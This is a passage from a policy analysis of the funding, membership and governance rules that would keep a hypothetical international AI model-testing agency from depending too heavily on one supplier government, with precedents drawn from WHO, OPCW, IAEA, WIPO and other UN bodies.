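A's exit would most resemble the American departure from WHO, when the agency lost expertise as well as money. But cyber tests go out of date much faster than skills in measles testing, which stay useful for years because the virus changes slowly. By the British institute's measure, open models catch up with closed ones in four to seven months. If the agency needed 18 months to build a new cyber team, then for the last 11 to 14 of those months anyone could download a model as capable as those A's companies had on the day A left.

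The United States also had more to lose than A would, because American scientists rely on flu samples from abroad. The strongest AI models come from a few companies, most of them American, so a government with those companies at home can test their models without anyone's help. It may not need other governments' help with foreign models either. For example, the American center assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 after its developer published it for anyone to download.

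A's AI companies could have more reason than its government to want A to stay in the agency. A developer that sells its models worldwide might rather go through one set of tests that fifty governments accept than separate tests in each market. These companies might lobby their government to stay, as American postal workers did over the UPU. But under the voluntary agreements that Britain and the United States use, a developer can also refuse to share a model even if its government has no objection.

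### The case for accepting the dependence

Governments with testing institutes would test models whether or not an international agency existed. Britain's institute had tested more than 30 models before any agency was close to existing, and its new funding is unrelated to one. On this view, A's threat to leave is weaker than it looks, because A would keep running its tests even though the agency could no longer use them. A would still have good reason to warn other countries about a dangerous cyber capability, since attacks on their networks could spread to its own.

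A second argument is that the agency would not be worth having without these governments. AEI's *Towards consensus on AI science and governance* argues that if the United States or China stopped taking part in the UN's work on AI, its resolutions would be "effectively impotent". It also expresses doubt that the UN can pay for its new AI bodies while Washington is reviewing its support for international organizations. An agency that limited its reliance on its largest supplier might have better rules but hardly any models to test.

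The first argument fits Britain better than the United States. The British institute publishes much of its work, while members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why the American center had stopped publishing. Tests that a government runs anyway help other countries only if those countries learn the results, and an agency is one of the few ways to give them a right to the results.

The second argument seems right about access. In September 2026 Britain had more money for testing than any other government but still could not test Mythos 5.1. The argument doesn't explain, though, why one government should run every test of a given kind. Australia and the EU's AI Office have already run basic cyber tests on open models, so other members could learn to do some of A's work. They still couldn't test a model that its developer, or the developer's government, refuses to share.

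## Funding and membership rules that would limit the pressure

Funding and membership rules can limit how much an agency loses when a government stops paying or stops testing, but they can't make a government share a model it wants to keep. UN bodies have already tried most of these rules. The hypothetical agency with three suppliers, which has $100 million a year in dues and 100 tests worth $400,000 each, gives a rough idea of what each rule would cost.

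### Paying for tests from dues

As long as A, B and C pay for the tests, they decide what to test. If the agency bought the tests from them at cost, its members would choose which risks to test for and could move work to another institute. The IAEA pays for routine inspections from its members' dues, which keeps individual donors from choosing the countries it inspects.

Dues would have to rise to $140 million. A, B and C would still save money, because the other members would now pay for half of the tests:

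| Member (millions of dollars a year) | Dues and tests now | Dues if the agency buys the tests | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 30.8 | −11.2 |
| B | 32 | 28 | −4 |
| C | 16 | 11.2 | −4.8 |
| 47 others | 50 | 70 | +20 |

Each of the 47 would pay about $425,000 more a year, and getting them to agree could take a long time. WHO's members froze their dues for decades before they approved the recent increases.

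The change would also let A withhold $30.8 million instead of $22 million. In their November 2025 budget decision, the OPCW's members stressed that everyone should pay "in full, and without conditions" and urged payment within 30 days of the bill (OPCW, 2025). Thirty-two members were in arrears at the time, and a year later a quarter of the budget was missing. The same decision encouraged members to bring all core activities into the regular budget but left the Syria missions to rely mainly on voluntary money.

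A faster penalty might help. Most agencies take away a member's vote only after two years of arrears, and the OPCW ran out of money in less than a year. An AI agency could stop sharing unpublished test results with a member that was six months late in paying. But this penalty would hurt A least, since A runs half of the tests itself.

### A ceiling on money and on tests

The United States, Germany, France and Britain supply almost half of the money for more than 200 multilateral organizations, Namira Samir writes for the Lowy Institute. She considers this concentration a deeper problem than earmarking. A ceiling on each member's dues is meant to limit such concentration. In 1985 Sweden's prime minister, Olof Palme, proposed lowering the UN's ceiling, then 25 percent, so that the UN would depend less on one government.

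A lower ceiling on any one member's share of OPCW dues would shift costs from the largest payers to the other members. Under the OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025), the United States owes exactly 22 percent, or €17.6 million, China owes €16.2 million, and the smallest members owe €800 each. A 15 percent ceiling would limit the United States and China to €12 million each. The other 191 members would together pay €9.8 million more, an increase of 21 percent. Germany's bill would rise from €4.6 million to about €5.6 million.

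If the United States had then withheld 80 percent of its dues, as it apparently did in 2026, the gap would have been €9.6 million instead of about €14 million, still more than the €8 million reserve. A lower ceiling therefore reduces the problem without removing it, and it is expensive for the other members.

A ceiling on money alone would also leave most of A's influence in place. If the agency let no government run more than 40 percent of the tests in any risk area, A would have to give up 18 of its 30 cyber tests, and B would have to give up three of its 15 tests on biological and chemical weapons. If B and C split the 18 cyber tests equally, the effective number of cyber suppliers would rise from one to 2.9. B and C can't take on those tests until they have people who know how to run them, so the agency would need to phase in this ceiling.

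### Limits on gifts

In the Grand Bargain of 2016, donors and aid agencies agreed that donors would give at least 30 percent of their humanitarian money with loose restrictions or none. By 2025 the signatories controlled 95 percent of the world's humanitarian spending, but the Lowy Institute article finds no lasting move away from earmarking. A target that donors can miss without consequence probably does little to reduce earmarking.

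An agency has more control over what it accepts. Weinlich and colleagues point out that it has no obligation to take a restricted gift. Its governing body could therefore require that:

- gifts pay only for budget lines that members have approved, and only up to the approved amount;
- each gift covers the full cost of the work, including staff;
- the agency publishes every agreement;
- no donor chooses which company's or country's models the agency tests.

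WHO's experience suggests that limiting gifts to approved budget lines is not enough without also limiting the amounts, since donors filled the popular lines and left the others short. The full-cost rule is meant to prevent what happened to the OPCW's Syria missions, which had to pause even though they had received gifts. The last rule matters more for an AI agency than for WHO, because without it a donor could pay for tests of its competitors' models and none of its own.

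The agency would lose some gifts under these rules. If A offered $10 million for cyber tests and the approved budget line was only $4 million short, the agency would have to refuse the other $6 million or persuade A to give it without restrictions.

### A reserve sized in months

The OPCW's €8 million reserve, equal to 35 days of its €83 million annual budget, covered only 40 percent of the €20 million shortfall. Most members had paid their dues earlier in the year. If the OPCW spent its budget evenly, the reserve and the roughly €60 million it had received in dues would have lasted until late October. Dallafior told members about the pause some four weeks later.

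The reserve was at least as large as members had intended. The OPCW budget decision sets a target of €8 million to €9 million and notes how much the agency relied on the reserve to cover ordinary delays. Covering the whole shortfall would have taken another €12 million, or 15 percent of one year's dues.

To survive a year without a member that pays 22 percent of the dues, an agency needs a reserve of 22 percent of its annual spending, or about 2.6 months' worth. If a member paying 20 percent is also a year late, it needs about five months' worth.

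The AI agency would need a larger reserve because it might have to replace A's testers as well as A's money. If that took 18 months, as in the earlier example, the agency would lose $33 million in dues from A. A new cyber team of 30 people would cost about $16 million over the same period, at IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year for each technical employee in the United States. The reserve should therefore hold about $49 million, or nearly six months of spending. Building it up over five years would raise members' dues by about 10 percent during that time.

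A would pay 22 percent of a fund meant mainly to protect the agency from A, and it might well object. Members would also have to refill the reserve after each use, and one cheap way to do that is to let late dues go into it automatically. Money that reaches the OPCW too late to spend in the year it was meant for counts as a surplus, and in 2025 members had to make an exception to keep €3.4 million of surplus from 2023. They put it into security work, the Syria missions and the general budget, and none of it into the reserve.

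### Contracts, notice and handover

A contract for in-kind testing could run for a fixed term, such as three years, whether or not the supplier stays a member. But an agency can't sue a government to make it run the tests, and the closest precedents aren't encouraging. The United States stopped paying for the climate panel's support unit partway through a reporting cycle, and it left WHO without paying its dues.

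A deposit held by the agency would be more reliable than a promise. Each supplier could deposit the value of one year's tests when it signed and get the money back at the end of the contract. For A that would be $20 million. The UN record contains no example of this, and a government that planned to keep its options open would probably refuse.

Longer notice has helped agencies plan, but it hasn't kept departing members paying. The ILO could budget for the American exit, but the United States withheld dues from both the ILO and WHO during the notice period. The AI agency should ask for notice at least as long as its longest replacement time (18 months in the example) and still expect A to stop helping on the first day of that period.

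The same reasoning applies to methods and data. A could refuse to hand over its test software when it left, but if it had been required to deposit a working copy every three months, the agency would lose at most three months of changes. The deposit would have to leave out tests that A runs in classified facilities and tests that would help attackers if leaked. The deposited software would also go out of date quickly unless someone kept using it.

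### A second supplier and a small staff

Some international agencies could keep doing their technical work, though less well, if one government left. When the OPCW investigates a suspected attack, it sends each sample to at least two laboratories it has approved in advance. Both inspection agencies also have their own laboratories. WHO could still choose flu vaccine strains if it lost one of its five centers.

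The AI agency already has three suppliers of biological and chemical weapons tests and three of safeguards tests, but only one of cyber tests. A second cyber team, with 15 people at B's institute, would cost about $5.3 million a year. Because B could build on that team if A left, the agency could also hold about $8 million less in its reserve.

A staff of 20 at the agency itself would cost another $7 million a year, not counting computing costs. They could keep the deposited software working, repeat a sample of the suppliers' tests, and run simple tests on open models. They couldn't replace a national institute, but they would notice if a supplier's results became late or careless, which an agency with no testers might miss.

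A second supplier in every area would not solve the problem of access. If A left and stopped its companies from sharing models, the second suppliers would let the agency keep 20 tests instead of ten, all on open models. To keep the other 80, the agency would need its own agreements with developers, which A's government could still block with an export-control order. The treaty could require members to give all the agency's testers equal access, but this would not bind A once it left.

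### Income from users

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) hardly depends on dues at all. It runs a system that lets an inventor file one international patent application instead of many national ones, and similar systems for trademarks and designs. WIPO's *Program of Work and Budget for 2026/27* forecasts income of 945 million Swiss francs over the two years:

| Source | Millions of francs | Share |
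|---|---|---|
| Patent fees | 717.7 | 76% |
| Trademark fees | 168.3 | 18% |
| Fees for designs and place names | 17.4 | 2% |
| Dues | 35.2 | 4% |
| Other | 6.5 | 1% |

WIPO plans to spend 885 million francs, before adjustments for items such as depreciation and retired employees' benefits. On that basis, it could lose every member's dues and still pay its bills. *No Breakthroughs at WIPO* reports that the United States wanted all references to the Sustainable Development Goals removed during the budget talks for these two years, but other members kept them in. This is only weak evidence that fees protect an agency, because the United States doesn't seem to have threatened WIPO.

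Fee income has its own risks. WIPO expects 5 percent fewer patent applications than it planned for in the previous two years. Intellectual Property Watch (2018) reported that WIPO was already looking for other sources of income because it depended so much on patent fees. Trademark fees brought in 16.9 percent of income in 2017, and the mix has barely changed since.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which sets safety and pollution rules for ships, charges member governments dues based mainly on the tonnage of the ships registered under their flags. In January 2026 the largest registries by carrying capacity were Liberia (447 million tons), Panama (350 million) and the Marshall Islands (318 million), according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). The IMO measures tonnage differently, so these figures are only a guide to who pays most. Because dues depend mainly on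 tonnage, the United States has little money to withhold from the IMO, but in October 2025 it threatened tariffs, visa restrictions and port charges against governments that supported a carbon price on shipping. Members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

Charging members by shipping tonnage can shift dues to small countries, because ships can fly their flags. If an AI agency charged members by the amount of AI development in their countries, dues would be concentrated in the United States, where most leading AI developers are. Without a ceiling, the United States could owe most of the budget. If developers learned to register their models in countries with low charges, as shipowners did with ships, those countries would gain influence without being able to test the models.

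The agency could instead charge developers directly. WIPO's fees work partly because no single payer matters. It expects about 560,000 patent applications over the two years, at roughly 1,300 francs each. The AI agency would have only a handful of payers. If it charged $400,000 a test, and three companies in A submitted the models for 80 of the 100 tests, those companies would pay $32 million of the $40 million in fees. Each could threaten to stop submitting models, which would lose the agency both the fees and the tests, so its managers would have a reason to avoid harsh findings.

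A compulsory levy would be safer than a fee for each test. Developers would pay a set share of their revenue into the general budget, regardless of their test results, and the levy could supply no more than perhaps a fifth of the total. But if governments collected the levy, they could withhold it as they can withhold dues. Fees paid directly to the agency would probably work only if fifty governments accepted its tests in place of their own, because developers would then have a reason to take part.

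Both governments and companies fund the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The ITU budget tables show 226.4 million francs in government dues for 2026–27, which cover about 69 percent of planned spending. Companies pay to join its technical work.

### Whether the governments with testing institutes would join

The strongest objection to all of these rules is that A might refuse to join an agency designed to resist its pressure, because A can already test its companies' models without one.

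Some people conclude that large contributors should have more say instead. At the International Monetary Fund, votes depend largely on how much each member contributes, and the United States holds about 16.5 percent of them, enough to block major decisions that need 85 percent. Governments with a real say over core money have less reason to earmark. This fits Weinlich and colleagues' observation that earmarking is moderate at the development banks, while it made up 79 percent of revenue at the UN's development agencies in 2017.

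Giving large payers more say doesn't guarantee that they will pay, however. In 1985 Congress voted to cut the American payment to the UN from 25 to 20 percent of the budget until members had votes in proportion to their dues. The General Assembly refused proportional voting but agreed in 1986 to seek consensus on its budgets, which in practice gives large payers considerable influence over them. The United States still ran up large arrears in the 1990s and again in 2025. A larger vote would also be dangerous in a testing agency, where A could use it to delay a finding about its own companies.

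A better compromise may be to give large contributors more say over the budget but none over findings. A budget could require the support of most members, including members who together pay at least 60 percent of the dues. A couldn't block a budget alone, but A and B together could. The agency's staff would publish findings on a fixed date without a vote. Members would also need a larger majority to dismiss the director-general. If abstentions had counted toward the total in the OPCW's 2002 vote, Bustani's opponents would have needed 66 votes to remove him, and they had 48.

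The limits on A's share of the testing could start loose and tighten over time. For example, A could run all of the cyber tests for the first two years, 70 percent for the next two, and 40 percent after that. The UPU's members accepted new postal rates partly because they could phase them in. But the dates for tightening the limits should be in the founding treaty, because an exception can become normal practice, as earmarking did at the UN.

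### Which rules the record supports

The ranking below reflects how well past cases support each rule, and the costs are for the invented agency.

| Rank | Rule | Best evidence | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second supplier and own staff | WHO's flu centers, the OPCW's laboratories | About $12 million a year | Doesn't secure access to models |
| 2 | Reserve of six months | The OPCW ran out with five weeks | $49 million, once | Works once, then needs refilling |
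| 3 | Core tests paid from dues | IAEA inspections | $20 million a year shifts to smaller members | A can withhold more |
| 4 | Limits on gifts | WHO's budget lines, the OPCW's Syria missions | Some gifts | Donors may go elsewhere |
| 5 | Regular handover of methods and data | Indirect, from the climate panel and WHO | Staff time | Goes out of date quickly |
| 6 | Lower ceiling on dues | Modest; disputes were severe even at 22% | Higher dues for other members | Misses tests and models |
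| 7 | Fees from developers | WIPO, under very different conditions | Little money, some independence | Dependence on a few companies |
| 8 | Longer notice | The ILO could plan; WHO lost the money anyway | Almost nothing | A can stop helping at once |

The ceiling on tests isn't in the table because no UN case shows how it would work. It would make sense to combine it with a second supplier, because without the ceiling, A might keep doing the work while B's new cyber team sat idle.

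A would probably accept a second supplier more easily than any limit on its own role, because it would lose no vote and could keep running its tests. The agency could also begin training B's team before A had decided whether to join.
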